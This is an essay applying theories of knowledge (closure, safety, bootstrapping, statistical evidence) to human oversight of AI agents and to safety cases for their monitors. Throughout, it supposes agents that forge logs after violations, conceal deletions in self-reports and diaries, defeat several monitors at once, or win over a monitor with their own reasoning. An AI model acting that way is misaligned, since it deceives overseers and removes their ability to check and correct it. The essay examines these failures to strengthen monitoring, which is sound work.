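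Their view helps the overseer in one respect. If the log would have shown an unauthorised connection, she can know that the agent made none, even though she doesn't know that the log is accurate or unfalsified. Her argument therefore fails at its first premise, but she keeps her knowledge of the run. She can find out what an agent did without first ruling out every possible forgery.

Safety theorists usually keep closure. On their view, the overseer either knows both what the agent connected to and that the log is accurate, or knows neither. Suppose a gateway that the agent can't reach writes the log, so that nobody could easily have falsified it. Her beliefs about the connections and the log are then both safe. If the agent could easily have broken the rule and hidden it, both beliefs are unsafe, because she would then have been wrong about both.

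Alspector-Kelly finds this an odd defence of closure, for much the same reason Schwarz criticised the safety condition. If falsification is a remote possibility, an overseer who believes her log is sound because her astrologer said so has as safe a belief as one who deduced it. The deduction adds nothing to the belief's safety, although closure was supposed to explain how deduction extends knowledge.

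He also offers a case in which safety itself seems to violate closure. A man sees on a closed-circuit monitor that his Lamborghini is in its parking space and infers that nobody has stolen it. The monitor could not easily show the car there if it were gone, so his belief that the car is in its space is safe. But the monitor could easily have failed, and he would then have phoned a friend. The friend, while driving off in the stolen car, would have assured him that it was in its space, and he would have made the same inference. That inference could therefore easily have led him to a false conclusion.

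A safety theorist can reply that inferring something from the monitor and inferring it from the friend are different methods, though philosophers disagree about whether this is a plausible way to distinguish methods. This matters to an overseer who asks the model what it did whenever her log is offline. If reading the log and asking the model count as one method, the model's unreliable answers could make her conclusions from the log unsafe too.

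### The price of rejecting closure

Saul Kripke's best-known objection to Nozick adds to the fake-barn story the detail that only the real barns are red. A driver who knows none of this sees a red barn. If it had not been a red barn, he would not have taken it for one, so his belief that it is a red barn is sensitive. But if it had not been a barn, it would have been a façade of another colour, and he would still have taken it for a barn. So on the simple sensitivity condition, he knows that it is a red barn but doesn't know that it is a barn.

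The overseer can end up in the same absurd position. Suppose her agent can alter its log when it runs on the green server but not when it runs on the blue one. Last night it ran on the blue server, and the log records the server correctly and shows no unauthorised connections. The agent would have made such a connection only on the green server, where it would have hidden it. The condition then implies that she knows the agent ran on the blue server and made no unauthorised connections, but doesn't know that it made no unauthorised connections.

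Holliday's *Epistemic Closure and Epistemic Logic I* describes the general concern as one of containment. Dretske and Nozick wanted closure to fail for possibilities such as disguised mules, but on a theory like theirs it may also fail where nobody wants it to. Kripke argued that on Nozick's theory such failures are everywhere.

Nozick's clause about method helps with the red barn case. The driver infers that he sees a barn from his belief that he sees a red one. If a green façade had been there instead, he would have had to infer that he saw a barn from some other belief, so the mistake doesn't count. Both beliefs are therefore sensitive. But this implies that he knows he is looking at a barn, and Alspector-Kelly thinks he doesn't, because he has never heard that the colour matters.

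Rejecting closure also seems to permit some strange statements. An overseer could report that her agent made no unauthorised connections, and add that she doesn't know whether the log she relied on is a forgery. Alspector-Kelly thinks people who reject closure can explain that this sounds wrong because nobody can sensibly say it about herself, though someone else may be able to say it about her. He imagines that he and his wife read a train timetable, and that a railway agent tells him it hasn't changed while she is buying coffee. He can then say that she knows when the train leaves, though she doesn't know that the timetable is unchanged. An engineer who has inspected the recorder might speak of the overseer in the same way.

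### Why a clean page is no evidence against forgery

Whether or not one accepts closure, the overseer can't use a clean log as evidence that nobody forged it. In the version of the 10,000 runs where the agent forges the log in 20 of its 100 bad runs, 76 logs show a violation and 9,924 are clean. Before she reads her log, the chance that it is forged is 0.2%. Once she sees that it is clean, the chance is 20 in 9,924, or about 0.2015%. It rises slightly because every forged log looks clean, while 76 of the others do not.

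The same page raises the probability that the run was good from 99% to about 99.76%. So it is evidence that the agent behaved well, but also slight evidence that someone forged the log. Similarly, the stripes are evidence that the animal is a zebra, but not that it isn't a disguised mule.

Many defenders of closure accept this and distinguish closure from transmission. Closure requires only that a person who knows P and deduces Q also knows Q, while transmission requires her to know Q *because* she deduced it. If transmission fails here, the overseer can still know that nobody falsified the log, but she must have learned it some other way. She would have to rely on what she knows about her recorder, much as a zoo visitor might rely on knowing that zoos have little reason to disguise their animals.

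General information about forgeries may not be enough for an overseer to know that a log is genuine. If she knows only that agents forge one log in 500, she is like someone who believes her lottery ticket will lose because the odds are against it. She is very probably right, but she has no evidence specific to this log. Evidence about the recorder that produced it, or about the agent's permissions, would be more useful.

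### A gauge that always agrees with itself

The overseer may try to get that evidence from the monitor's record. Jonathan Vogel described the problem with this in 2000, and Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* sets out Vogel's example step by step. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works, though it does. One day she sees it read "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the reading matched the tank this time. She does this for many days, finds the gauge right every time, and concludes that it is reliable.

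Philosophers call it bootstrapping when, for example, an overseer reads her dashboard on 365 nights, believes it each time, and then concludes that it was right 365 times. She would have reached the same conclusion about her crashed dashboard.

Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, which allows a reliable gauge to give Roxanne knowledge even if she has no reason to think it reliable. Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem affects every theory that lets people learn from a source before they have reason to trust it. The obvious remedy is to require the reason first, but Wright (2011), in *Frictional Coherentism*, presents the resulting difficulty as a dilemma. People could hardly establish that perception is reliable without using their eyes and ears. If they need to know it is reliable before they can learn anything by perception, they can never learn anything that way, but if they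 don't need to know this first, they can apparently bootstrap.

Titelbaum objects to bootstrapping by comparing it to a bet that can't lose. Roxanne can predict before she starts that every reading will count in the gauge's favour. She will end up with a justified belief that the gauge is reliable if it is, and nothing she does will count against it if it isn't. Titelbaum holds that no correct theory should let such an investigation justify anything. He imagines a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell tales of his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The jester is a ladies' man and tells the truth, but the king learns nothing, because his order ensured that he would hear the same sort of tales either way.

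An overseer can also ask a model whether it is honest, but an honest model and a competent schemer would both say yes. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) illustrates the same problem with Raymond, who visits an island of knights, who answer correctly, knaves, who answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. Raymond asks a man, "Are you a knight?", and the man says yes. A knave would also have said yes, so the answer doesn't help Raymond tell knights from knaves. If the three types are equally common and fools say yes half the time, the answer raises the chance that the man is a knight from 33% to 40%, but only because some fools would have said no.

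Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that it is a mistake to trust a source on any subject without a prior reason to think it reliable, and that there is nothing especially wrong with asking a source about itself. If he is right, the overseer gains nothing by asking the model about something more ordinary instead, such as which servers it contacted, because she needs a reason to trust the model before either answer can justify a belief.

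### The same circle inside an AI system

Bootstrapping is harder to spot when an AI system produces several documents that seem to confirm one another than when one person reads one gauge. Suppose the overseer asks an agent whether it deleted any files, and it says no. She checks its work diary, which mentions no deletions. If the agent wrote the diary, she has compared two of its own statements. Their agreement is some evidence that the agent wasn't confused, since a careless agent might have contradicted itself. But an agent that wanted to hide a deletion would have denied it when asked and left it out of the diary.

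The circle can also form without the overseer. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes an agent that asks a "risk expert" tool how dangerous a task is. The tool passes the question to a second language model, which answers "high risk". Because the answer came through a tool, the software records it exactly as it would record a database search result, and the agent then treats the second model's opinion as an observed fact.

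Romanchuk and Bondar want software to sort tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the world. Computation tools sort or filter what observers have reported. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which the software should never count as observations. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that if software ignores these differences and lets models influence which claims it accepts, circular justification is unavoidable, and that a better second model wouldn't help. Their argument rests on assumptions about how people build agents, and they did not test it on working systems.

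Their classification seems too strict about models and too lenient about databases. A monitor's verdict can be evidence, even if weak, once someone has measured it against independent answers, as Yeadon and colleagues did with physics solutions. A database query returns the agent's own words if the agent wrote the entry. To tell whether her check is circular, the overseer has to find out who wrote the content as well as what kind of tool delivered it.

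Checking a model with a separate monitor can also be circular. Davies and Bearman list a failure, which they attribute to Anthropic's work on recent incidents, in which a monitor reads a model's chain of thought and accepts the model's argument that its actions are permissible. The overseer then receives the model's own judgment of its conduct, presented as the monitor's.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

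The overseer may still know what her agent did. Her log may be sound and give her that knowledge, although she can't show that it does. She would then know that the agent made no unauthorised connections, but she wouldn't know that she knows it.

Philosophers disagree about how hard this second kind of knowledge is to get. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm thought that people can't usually tell whether they are in a Gettier case, so they usually don't know that they know. Richard Feldman was more optimistic, because people very rarely discover that they have been in one. Mylan Engel replied that most victims would never find out. Henry, for example, will not learn about the façades unless he stops the car. Likewise, an overseer who has found no forged logs in five years has good evidence that clumsy forgeries are rare, but little evidence about convincing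 ones.

Michael Roth thought the overseer could ignore remote possibilities of this kind as long as they don't come true. According to the encyclopedia, however, what she may ignore depends on what she is trying to know. She may be able to disregard a remote forgery when she is asking what the agent did, but she has to rule it out when she is asking whether her log gives her knowledge. The difference would matter to a company that wanted to assure a regulator that its monitoring works, and not only that last night's run was clean.

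Pritchard calls a true belief reflectively lucky if it would be false in nearly all the nearby worlds that are consistent with what the person can know by reflection alone. Which worlds count as nearby depends only on what she can discover by thinking. A world with a forged log therefore counts as no further away than her own if it would look the same to her, even if forging the log would have required an impossible break-in. Pritchard holds that ordinary knowledge is compatible with this luck, but that a more demanding, reflective kind of knowledge is not.

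The definition may not cover as many beliefs as he intends. The encyclopedia points out that for every world where a malicious demon deceives people, there is another where a kind demon makes their beliefs true, so it isn't obvious that the beliefs are false in nearly all such worlds. Nor is it obvious that an overseer's beliefs based on the pages she reads are false in nearly all worlds that look like hers, since many of those worlds contain a well-behaved agent. She can also examine the recorder, whereas someone worried about demons can't step outside his own experience to check for one.

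### What breaks the circle

Roxanne can avoid circular reasoning by checking the gauge against a dipstick in the tank. Titelbaum notes that philosophers say little about what makes such a check independent, but his account of bootstrapping suggests that it must at least be able to show that the gauge is wrong. A dipstick comes out dry if the tank is empty, whatever the gauge reads. Roxanne still has to trust the dipstick, and a sceptic will ask how she checked that. But a faulty gauge doesn't make a dipstick faulty, so she is no longer relying on the gauge's own readings to show that it is accurate.

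A protective measure can make error more remote for an overseer, so that much more would have to go wrong before she was misled, or it can give her evidence that error is remote.

Moving the recorder to a machine that the agent can't write to makes the overseer's belief about what the agent did safer, because the agent would have to break into another computer to falsify the log. By the safety condition, that may be enough for her to know what it did. But the log looks the same to her as before, so if an engineer moved the recorder without telling her, she would have no new reason for her belief. To get one, she has to learn about the move, preferably by checking the permissions herself.

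Tamper-evident logging mostly helps an overseer detect changes to a log; it doesn't make the file harder to alter. The software attaches to each entry a short code, calculated from that entry and the code before it, so changing the fortieth entry changes its code and every code after it. If the overseer keeps a copy of the latest code where the agent can't write, she can recalculate the series and compare the result with her copy. A match is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file since she saved the code. It doesn't show that the recorder captured every event, or that the entries were true when the software first saved them.

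Known test cases also give evidence about a monitor's reliability. Suppose engineers plant 60 violations and the monitor catches every one. A monitor that misses 5% of such violations would catch all 60 in only about one test in 22, so the result is fairly good evidence that this one misses fewer than 5%. Unlike Roxanne's readings, the test could have shown that the monitor was unreliable. However, it doesn't make error a more remote possibility unless someone repairs the faults it reveals.

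Outside access means letting someone who doesn't work for the developer examine the model and its records. It gives the overseer, or the public, a judgement from someone with different software and less reason to hope for a good result. It doesn't make forgery harder either.

### Two signals with one cause

A second signal can help protect an overseer from spoofing, because both signals would have to go wrong to mislead her together. Their agreement is also evidence that neither is being spoofed, since they could have disagreed. The second signal helps less if the two tend to fail together.

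Suppose two monitors each miss 5 of 100 bad runs and never raise a false alarm. If their failures in bad runs are independent, both miss the same run in only 0.25% of bad runs. Now suppose the agent defeats both at once in 4 of the 100 bad runs, perhaps because both read files it can edit, and their remaining failures are independent. Each monitor still misses 5 bad runs in total, so its individual accuracy is unchanged.

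| Monitors | Bad runs that look clean, out of 100 | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 20 |
| Two, with independent failures | 0.25 | 400 |
| Two, with a shared cause in 4 bad runs | about 4 | about 25 |
| Two that always fail together | 5 | 20 |

With the shared cause, the second monitor raises the ratio only from 20 to 25. Adding eight more monitors that read the same files would not raise it above 25, because the same 4 bad runs would defeat them all. The limit is again 1/f, where f is now the share of bad runs in which the shared cause operates.

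The model produces its own self-report, work diary and chain of thought, so the three have a common cause. If it decides to conceal something, it can adjust all three to the extent that it controls them. A gateway's log has a different cause, and an activation probe's reading has a partly different one.

Some second signals only restate the first. Davies and Bearman mention an OpenAI report that printed excerpts from agents' chains of thought beside "plain-language interpretations", presumably because the excerpts were hard to read. The interpretations help a reader understand the excerpts, but they can't confirm that the excerpts were honest.

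### Five conditions for trusting a chain of thought

Davies and Bearman show how much an overseer would need to establish for a single signal. They describe chain-of-thought monitoring as a chain of five conditions and, for each condition, choose at least one indicator that AI developers could publish. They picked these from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether an outsider could verify the result without trusting the developer. They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose, and gave all three the same marks.

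| Condition | One way it fails | Indicator | Outside verifiability | Disclosure by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and complex reasoning needs it | The model reasons internally without text | Outside access to raw text; details of the model's basic design | 5 for access, 3 for design | Partial |
| People can read it | It drifts into compressed, unnatural language | Legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 | 4 | Partial |
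| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | The model justifies an answer it had already settled on | Scores on several kinds of faithfulness test | 4 | Partial |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or colludes with the model | Share of harmful behaviour that escapes | 3 | Partial |
| It adds something to watching actions alone | Monitors do as well without it | Gain in performance from reading it | 2 | Full |

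The first condition has two indicators because a model can keep writing a chain of thought that it no longer needs. Press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra's design lets it do more of its reasoning outside the text, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. An outsider who could read only the text could tell that a chain of thought existed, but might not be able to tell how much of the reasoning it contained.

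The third condition needs several tests because a chain of thought can be unfaithful in different ways, and a model can do well on one test but fail others. Researchers use tests with hints to look for after-the-fact justification. They can also alter the text and see whether performance falls, as it should if the model relies on the text's content. To find hidden messages, they reword the text without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss.

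The audit is only partly reassuring. Davies and Bearman say that publishing the full set of indicators is feasible because each has been reported by at least one developer. But all three developers disclose the first four only partially, which typically means that a company covered a single method or subject, published the result in a research paper, or gave summaries without raw data. The only indicator that all three fully disclose scored lowest for how easily outsiders can verify it. This comparison is weak evidence, since two people assigned and reviewed the scores and defined only the ends of the scale.

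Outside access comes first in the chain partly because the other indicators depend on it. An outsider can't repeat a test of legibility, faithfulness or detection without the text that the developer tested. Without access, a reader who takes a company's published scores as proof that its monitoring can be trusted is relying on the company's word about itself, much as Raymond relies on the man he is questioning. The scores may be accurate, and Davies and Bearman don't accuse anyone of inventing them, but five scores from one developer are not independent evidence because they all come from the same source.

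An all-clear from a monitor that reads the chain of thought depends on all four conditions, and an overseer can have good evidence for each one but still doubt that they all hold. Suppose she is 95% confident that the first condition holds, and 95% confident of each of the next three given the ones before it. She should then be only about 81% confident that all four hold. Philosophers find the same problem with closure when a deduction has many premises. For example, an author may know each claim in her book and still expect the book to contain a mistake.

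The chain also leaves out whether a monitor covers all of a model's activity. Davies and Bearman set that question aside and don't claim that the chain is complete, but they note that outside testing has found weaknesses in coverage. An overseer could be satisfied that all five conditions hold and still be wrong about a run that the monitor didn't cover.

Publishing the indicators would give people evidence about how near an error is, but would not by itself move it further away. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that the risk to a company's reputation may not be enough to make it keep its models monitorable.

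Davies and Bearman recommend a second audit by evaluators who work inside the companies or by an independent verification body. Developers have some reason to be cautious, since raw chains of thought can contain dangerous information and competitors could train their own models on them. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to qualified outsiders. There is a precedent in a pilot assessment this year, in which several developers gave METR access to internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms. An evaluator with such access still depends on the company's computers to deliver the text, but she can set the model her own tasks, and the results may contradict what the company has published.

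## Does knowledge matter if the overseer is very probably right?

An overseer has until noon to decide whether to send customers the software that her agent repaired overnight. One run in a hundred contains a violation, and releasing the software from such a run would cost the company about $1 million. For $2,000, a colleague could review the run by hand and would certainly find any violation. The overseer's log shows no violation. The agent cannot alter the log, which catches 95% of bad runs, so the chance that this run was bad is about 0.05%. Skipping the review has an expected cost of about $500, so she should skip it. If the agent could forge the log and did so in every bad run, the chance would be 1% and the expected cost $10,000, so she should pay for the review.

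This calculation depends on probabilities and costs, not on whether the overseer has knowledge. Suppose another agent breaks a rule in only one run in 2,000, and its monitor has crashed. The chance that last night's run was bad is again 0.05%, so this agent's overseer should also skip the review. Many philosophers would say that only the first overseer knows her agent behaved, but since both should skip the review, it is hard to see why the company should pay anything to turn the second overseer's belief into knowledge.

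In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) put the objection even more strongly by asking you to choose the criminal courts your children will live under. The courts in System A convict only when they know, or think they know, that the accused is guilty. Those in System B have a weaker claim to knowledge but are less likely to convict an innocent person. Enoch et al. think choosing System A would be "an objectionable kind of epistemological fetishism". Similarly, if one monitor wrongly clears three runs in 1,000 and another wrongly clears one, customers have good reason to prefer the second, even if only the first gives knowledge.

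### Market share and an eyewitness

The same three philosophers still think people are right to distrust some evidence that makes a conclusion probable. Their version of the Blue Bus case adds an eyewitness, who is absent from Vandenburgh's. A bus has harmed someone, and a witness who is right about 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In a second version, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The chance of error is 30% in both, yet courts readily rely on the witness and typically refuse to find against the company on its market share alone.

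Enoch and colleagues attribute the difference to sensitivity. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have called it a Blue Bus, but the market share would have been the same. They treat sensitivity as a merit in a belief without insisting that knowledge requires it, so cases like the rubbish chute need not refute their account. DNA evidence also involves statistics, but they think it is sensitive, because investigators would probably not have found the suspect's DNA at the scene if he had been innocent.

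People also react differently to the two kinds of mistake. If the witness turns out to be wrong, they want an explanation, such as poor light. If they relied on the market share and were wrong, they don't look for one, since they expected to be wrong three times in ten. An overseer would likewise look for a fault in the recorder if her working log missed a violation, but if she had relied only on her agent's good record, she would just have been unlucky.

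But courts exist to settle disputes and deter crime, and Enoch and colleagues doubt that they should accept more errors to gain knowledge. They instead defend courts' reluctance to convict on statistics alone by appealing to incentives, an idea they take from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Suppose John is standing outside a stadium where 98% of the crowd got in without paying. If a court would convict him on that figure alone, it would convict him whether or not he bought a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. Video of the gate would give him a reason, because what it shows depends on what he does.

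Before the event, John cares whether the court will leave him alone if he pays. Afterwards, we would state the same fact by saying that the court would not have convicted him if he had paid. This is the sensitivity condition applied to the verdict, which is why evidence that supports knowledge often also provides good incentives. Michael Pardo has argued that safety should matter in law instead. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against Pardo and remain sceptical about letting the theory of knowledge guide legal policy.

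The incentive argument applies directly to training an AI model. Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever its log is clean, and the agent forges the log after every violation. Good and bad runs then earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't discourage violations, even if 99% of the rewarded runs are good. The developer could still use the log to predict that the next run will probably be good, but not to train the agent to avoid violations.

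The comparison with John fails if the developer's evidence is about copies of one model. John cannot control the rest of the crowd, but the copies share dispositions from the same training, so their violation rate is more like one person's record than like facts about strangers. Enoch and colleagues suggest that character evidence may be a kind of statistical evidence about a single person, and note that using it can give people a reason to avoid acquiring a bad record. A developer could likewise penalise a model for the violation rate of all its copies, provided the copies can't hide their violations from the count.

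### Blame without evidence about the individual

Blame may require more than a high probability for reasons that have nothing to do with incentives. Enoch and colleagues raised this possibility only tentatively in 2012. Enoch and Spectre later examined it in *Statistical Resentment*, using the example of an office where almost everyone speaks ill of their colleagues behind their backs. This is strong evidence that a particular colleague does this to you, but resenting her on that basis alone would seem ridiculous. If a reliable mutual colleague told you what she had said, your resentment could be justified, even though he might be mistaken.

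Praise raises the same problem. If analytic philosophers commonly have the courage to speak truth to power, that alone is no basis for praising two particular ones for their courage. But a physician would be negligent to ignore statistics when diagnosing a patient. The idea that people deserve individual treatment doesn't fully explain this difference, because it also seems wrong to resent someone for something she hasn't yet done, however much you know about her personally. Enoch and Spectre suggest that there may be no fully unified explanation.

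Suppose an overseer finds that an agent on her company's network has contacted a forbidden server, but she can't tell from the records which agent it was. One supplier provides 70% of the agents on the network. She can reasonably suspend that supplier's agents first, much as a physician first tests for the most likely disease. But she shouldn't fine the supplier or accuse its engineers until she has evidence that would probably have been different if another supplier's agent had made the connection.

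### Does trust require knowledge?

Vandenburgh thinks knowledge matters even when nobody is to blame. He takes trusting an algorithm to mean treating its output as sufficient for belief. He accepts the knowledge norm, under which it is appropriate to believe something only if you know it. He also assumes that a source is trustworthy only if it puts people in a position to believe its outputs appropriately. So an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are true.

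He supports this by claiming that people need knowledge before they can stop inquiring into a question and before they can act on the answer. He applies the same standard to human informants, arguing that we should not trust someone who says what she knows 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%. By this standard, the overseer with the crashed monitor may believe that her agent very probably behaved, but she should not believe outright that it did or treat the question as closed.

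The claim about action is the hardest to accept. Physicians act on statistics, and it can be sensible to avoid a sandwich shop with a bad record without knowing that today's sandwiches are bad. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for work involving Astra because it had determined that these models "may have a critical level of cyber capability". If it had waited until it knew that they did, the precautions could have come too late.

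A defender of the norm can reply that OpenAI did know the capability was a real possibility, and acted on that knowledge. An overseer could similarly act on her knowledge that the risk of a bad run is 1%. This reply keeps the norm but requires her to know the risk. If she calculated the 1% from a year of logs that her agent could have forged, the figure might be right only by luck.

Vandenburgh's claim about ending inquiry matters more in practice. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning (training by reward) run on hold while it did smaller experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

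Someone who reasons only with probabilities can explain that delay too. More evidence is worth having if it could change a decision and costs less than the expected loss it prevents. For the overseer whose agent forges every bad log, the manual review costs $2,000 and prevents an expected loss of $10,000. Reading the log a second time would be worthless to her even if it were free, because the log would look the same whatever the agent had done.

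### What a good model of the adversary contains

This suggests a more general defense of relying on probabilities. A careful model of how an agent might deceive its overseer already accounts for the cases of luck. For the stopped clock, the overseer asks how likely the same reading would be if the agent had misbehaved. For the fake barns, she asks how many of the logs she might have opened are forgeries, and for the would-be forger, she also considers forgeries that never took place. Once her estimate includes all this, deciding whether she also has knowledge seems to add nothing.

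A good model also has to cover errors that occur together. Suppose two companies each run 100 agents and receive 100 clean readings, and each reading has a 1% chance of being false. At the first company the risks are independent, because each agent has different software and its own recorder. At the second, all the agents are copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that this model breaks a rule in every run and hides it. The expected number of false readings is the same:

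Independent risks: 100 × 0.01 = 1

One shared risk: 0.01 × 100 = 1

The chance of having no false readings at all is about 36.6% (0.99^100) at the first company and 99% at the second.

| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false readings | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 36.6% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 10 | about 6 in a billion | 1% |
| Chance of all 100 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

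If each false reading costs $10,000 regardless of how many others there are, both companies have an expected loss of $10,000. But if more than ten hidden violations would make either company collapse, the second is over a million times as likely to collapse. An overseer who looked at one reading at a time would see the same 1% risk at both.

The shared risk also takes much less work to investigate. Manually reviewing one run at the second company would show whether all 100 readings were false, while the same review at the first company would reveal nothing about the other 99. Real copies would probably not behave so uniformly, so the second company would need to review more than one run, but it would still learn more from each review than the first company would.

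Asking whether the overseer knows that a particular run was clean could easily miss this difference, since her evidence about that run may be equally good at both companies. The probabilities are more informative here than a verdict about knowledge, but they are only as good as the model behind them. An overseer who has never thought of forgery may make no arithmetic errors and still calculate a 0.05% risk when the true figure is 1%. Thinking about a stopped clock would have helped her, because she would then have asked whether her log could look clean after a bad run.

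### Arguments that a system is safe

Engineers in dangerous industries deal with this problem by writing safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic has sketched some for AI and says that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, it would conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. A safety case can therefore provide the kind of number needed for a decision, but it must also justify that number.

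*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way to write assurance cases. The main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence, and the smaller claims should guarantee the main one as far as possible. For example, an overseer who wants to show that her agent made no unauthorised connection could argue that the recorder captured every connection, that nobody altered the record, and that the record contains no unauthorised connection. Together these claims guarantee her conclusion. With this method she must also say what evidence she has that nobody altered the record, a question that someone who simply reads the record can overlook.

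Bloomfield and Rushby add that evidence must distinguish a claim from its negation. One measure they discuss uses the same two probabilities as the likelihood ratio, with E for the evidence and C for the claim:

(Pr(E | C) − Pr(E | not C)) / (Pr(E | C) + Pr(E | not C))

This is (1 − 0.05) / (1 + 0.05), or about 0.90, for a clean reading from the log that catches 95% of bad runs. It is zero for a log that the agent forges after every violation, however rare violations are. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer informal judgements to such numbers, but the comparison can still expose weak evidence. In their example, engineers have checked a tool that judges test results, but only on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the check provides no evidence of how the tool handles the new ones. The same doubt applies to a monitor tested only on an older AI model.

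The whole argument must also meet what Bloomfield and Rushby call the indefeasibility criterion. Whoever makes the argument must have dealt with every doubt they have identified, and no credible doubt that would change the conclusion may remain. The idea comes from Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, who replied to Gettier in 1969 by proposing that knowledge is justified true belief that no further truth would defeat. Smith's belief about the man with ten coins fails this test, because he would lose his reason for it if he learned that Jones would not get the job.

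Lehrer and Paxson's condition covers truths that people may never discover, but engineers can respond only to doubts they can find. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for a thorough search for defeaters. Some defeaters weaken the support that evidence gives, as when an engineer finds that the agent had permission to edit its log. Others are evidence against the conclusion, such as another server's record of a forbidden connection. The engineers must show that each defeater is mistaken, or change the system or the argument. They may also accept a small remaining doubt, but only deliberately. A separate team can help by arguing that the system is unsafe, since people who build a case in its favour tend to notice evidence that supports their case.

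This leaves open how much doubt is too much. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. For illustration, it assumes that the only doubt left is a minor one about how quickly monitoring detects attacks, then sets that doubt aside and weighs the remaining evidence. It notes that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for sufficient evidence, presumably because the right one depends on the use. A doubt about forgery would be harder to set aside, because it concerns whether the monitor detects anything at all.

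The numbers are also hard to combine. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in such arguments and found that all could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in separate claims only if the claims are independent. For the two companies with 100 agents, multiplication would give 36.6% confidence that no reading was false. That is correct for the first company and far too low for the second, and neither company could tell from it that 100 readings might fail together.

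### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI made safety cases part of its plans after the incidents of 2026. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which an agent may learn to cheat for reward. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines did not cover deployment.

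Several of the measures respond to specific doubts about monitoring signals. OpenAI recommended storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them once written, and using monitors that catch a high share of misaligned actions. It also advised developers to track how often models recognise tests. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to write reasoning that evades monitors.

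By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also described several layers of protection, so that if one failed, others could prevent or limit the harm. The extra layers help less if one failure can defeat several of them, for example if an agent that escapes its isolated test environment can also switch off its monitor. A good safety case would treat this possibility as a defeater rather than simply counting the layers.

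Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports a broader proposal on 30 November. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would focus on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A developer could not meet such a requirement just by showing that its models rarely misbehaved.

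### Which decisions depend on the difference?

An overseer doesn't need knowledge to take precautions. If there is a 5% chance that an agent would forge its log, and the agent has no need to edit the file, she should remove its permission to do so. To decide on a single release, she needs to know the chance of a bad run, the harm that missing one would do and the resources another check would take. She doesn't need to settle whether Henry knows that he sees a barn. If the company plans thousands of releases, or one that it can't reverse, she also needs to know which errors could happen together.

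When the overseer has to hold someone responsible, or reward an agent for its conduct, her evidence should depend on what that person or agent did. A high probability isn't enough. Whether she needs knowledge to report to a regulator depends on what she says. If she says that the agent contacted no forbidden servers, she presents herself as knowing it. She claims no more than her evidence supports if she instead reports a 0.05% chance that it did and explains that the figure comes from the agent's past record because the monitor had crashed.

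The difference matters particularly when the overseer decides whether to stop testing a monitor. If she judged the crashed dashboard by how often it was right, she might decide it needed no more tests and stop planting the violations that could have shown her it had crashed.
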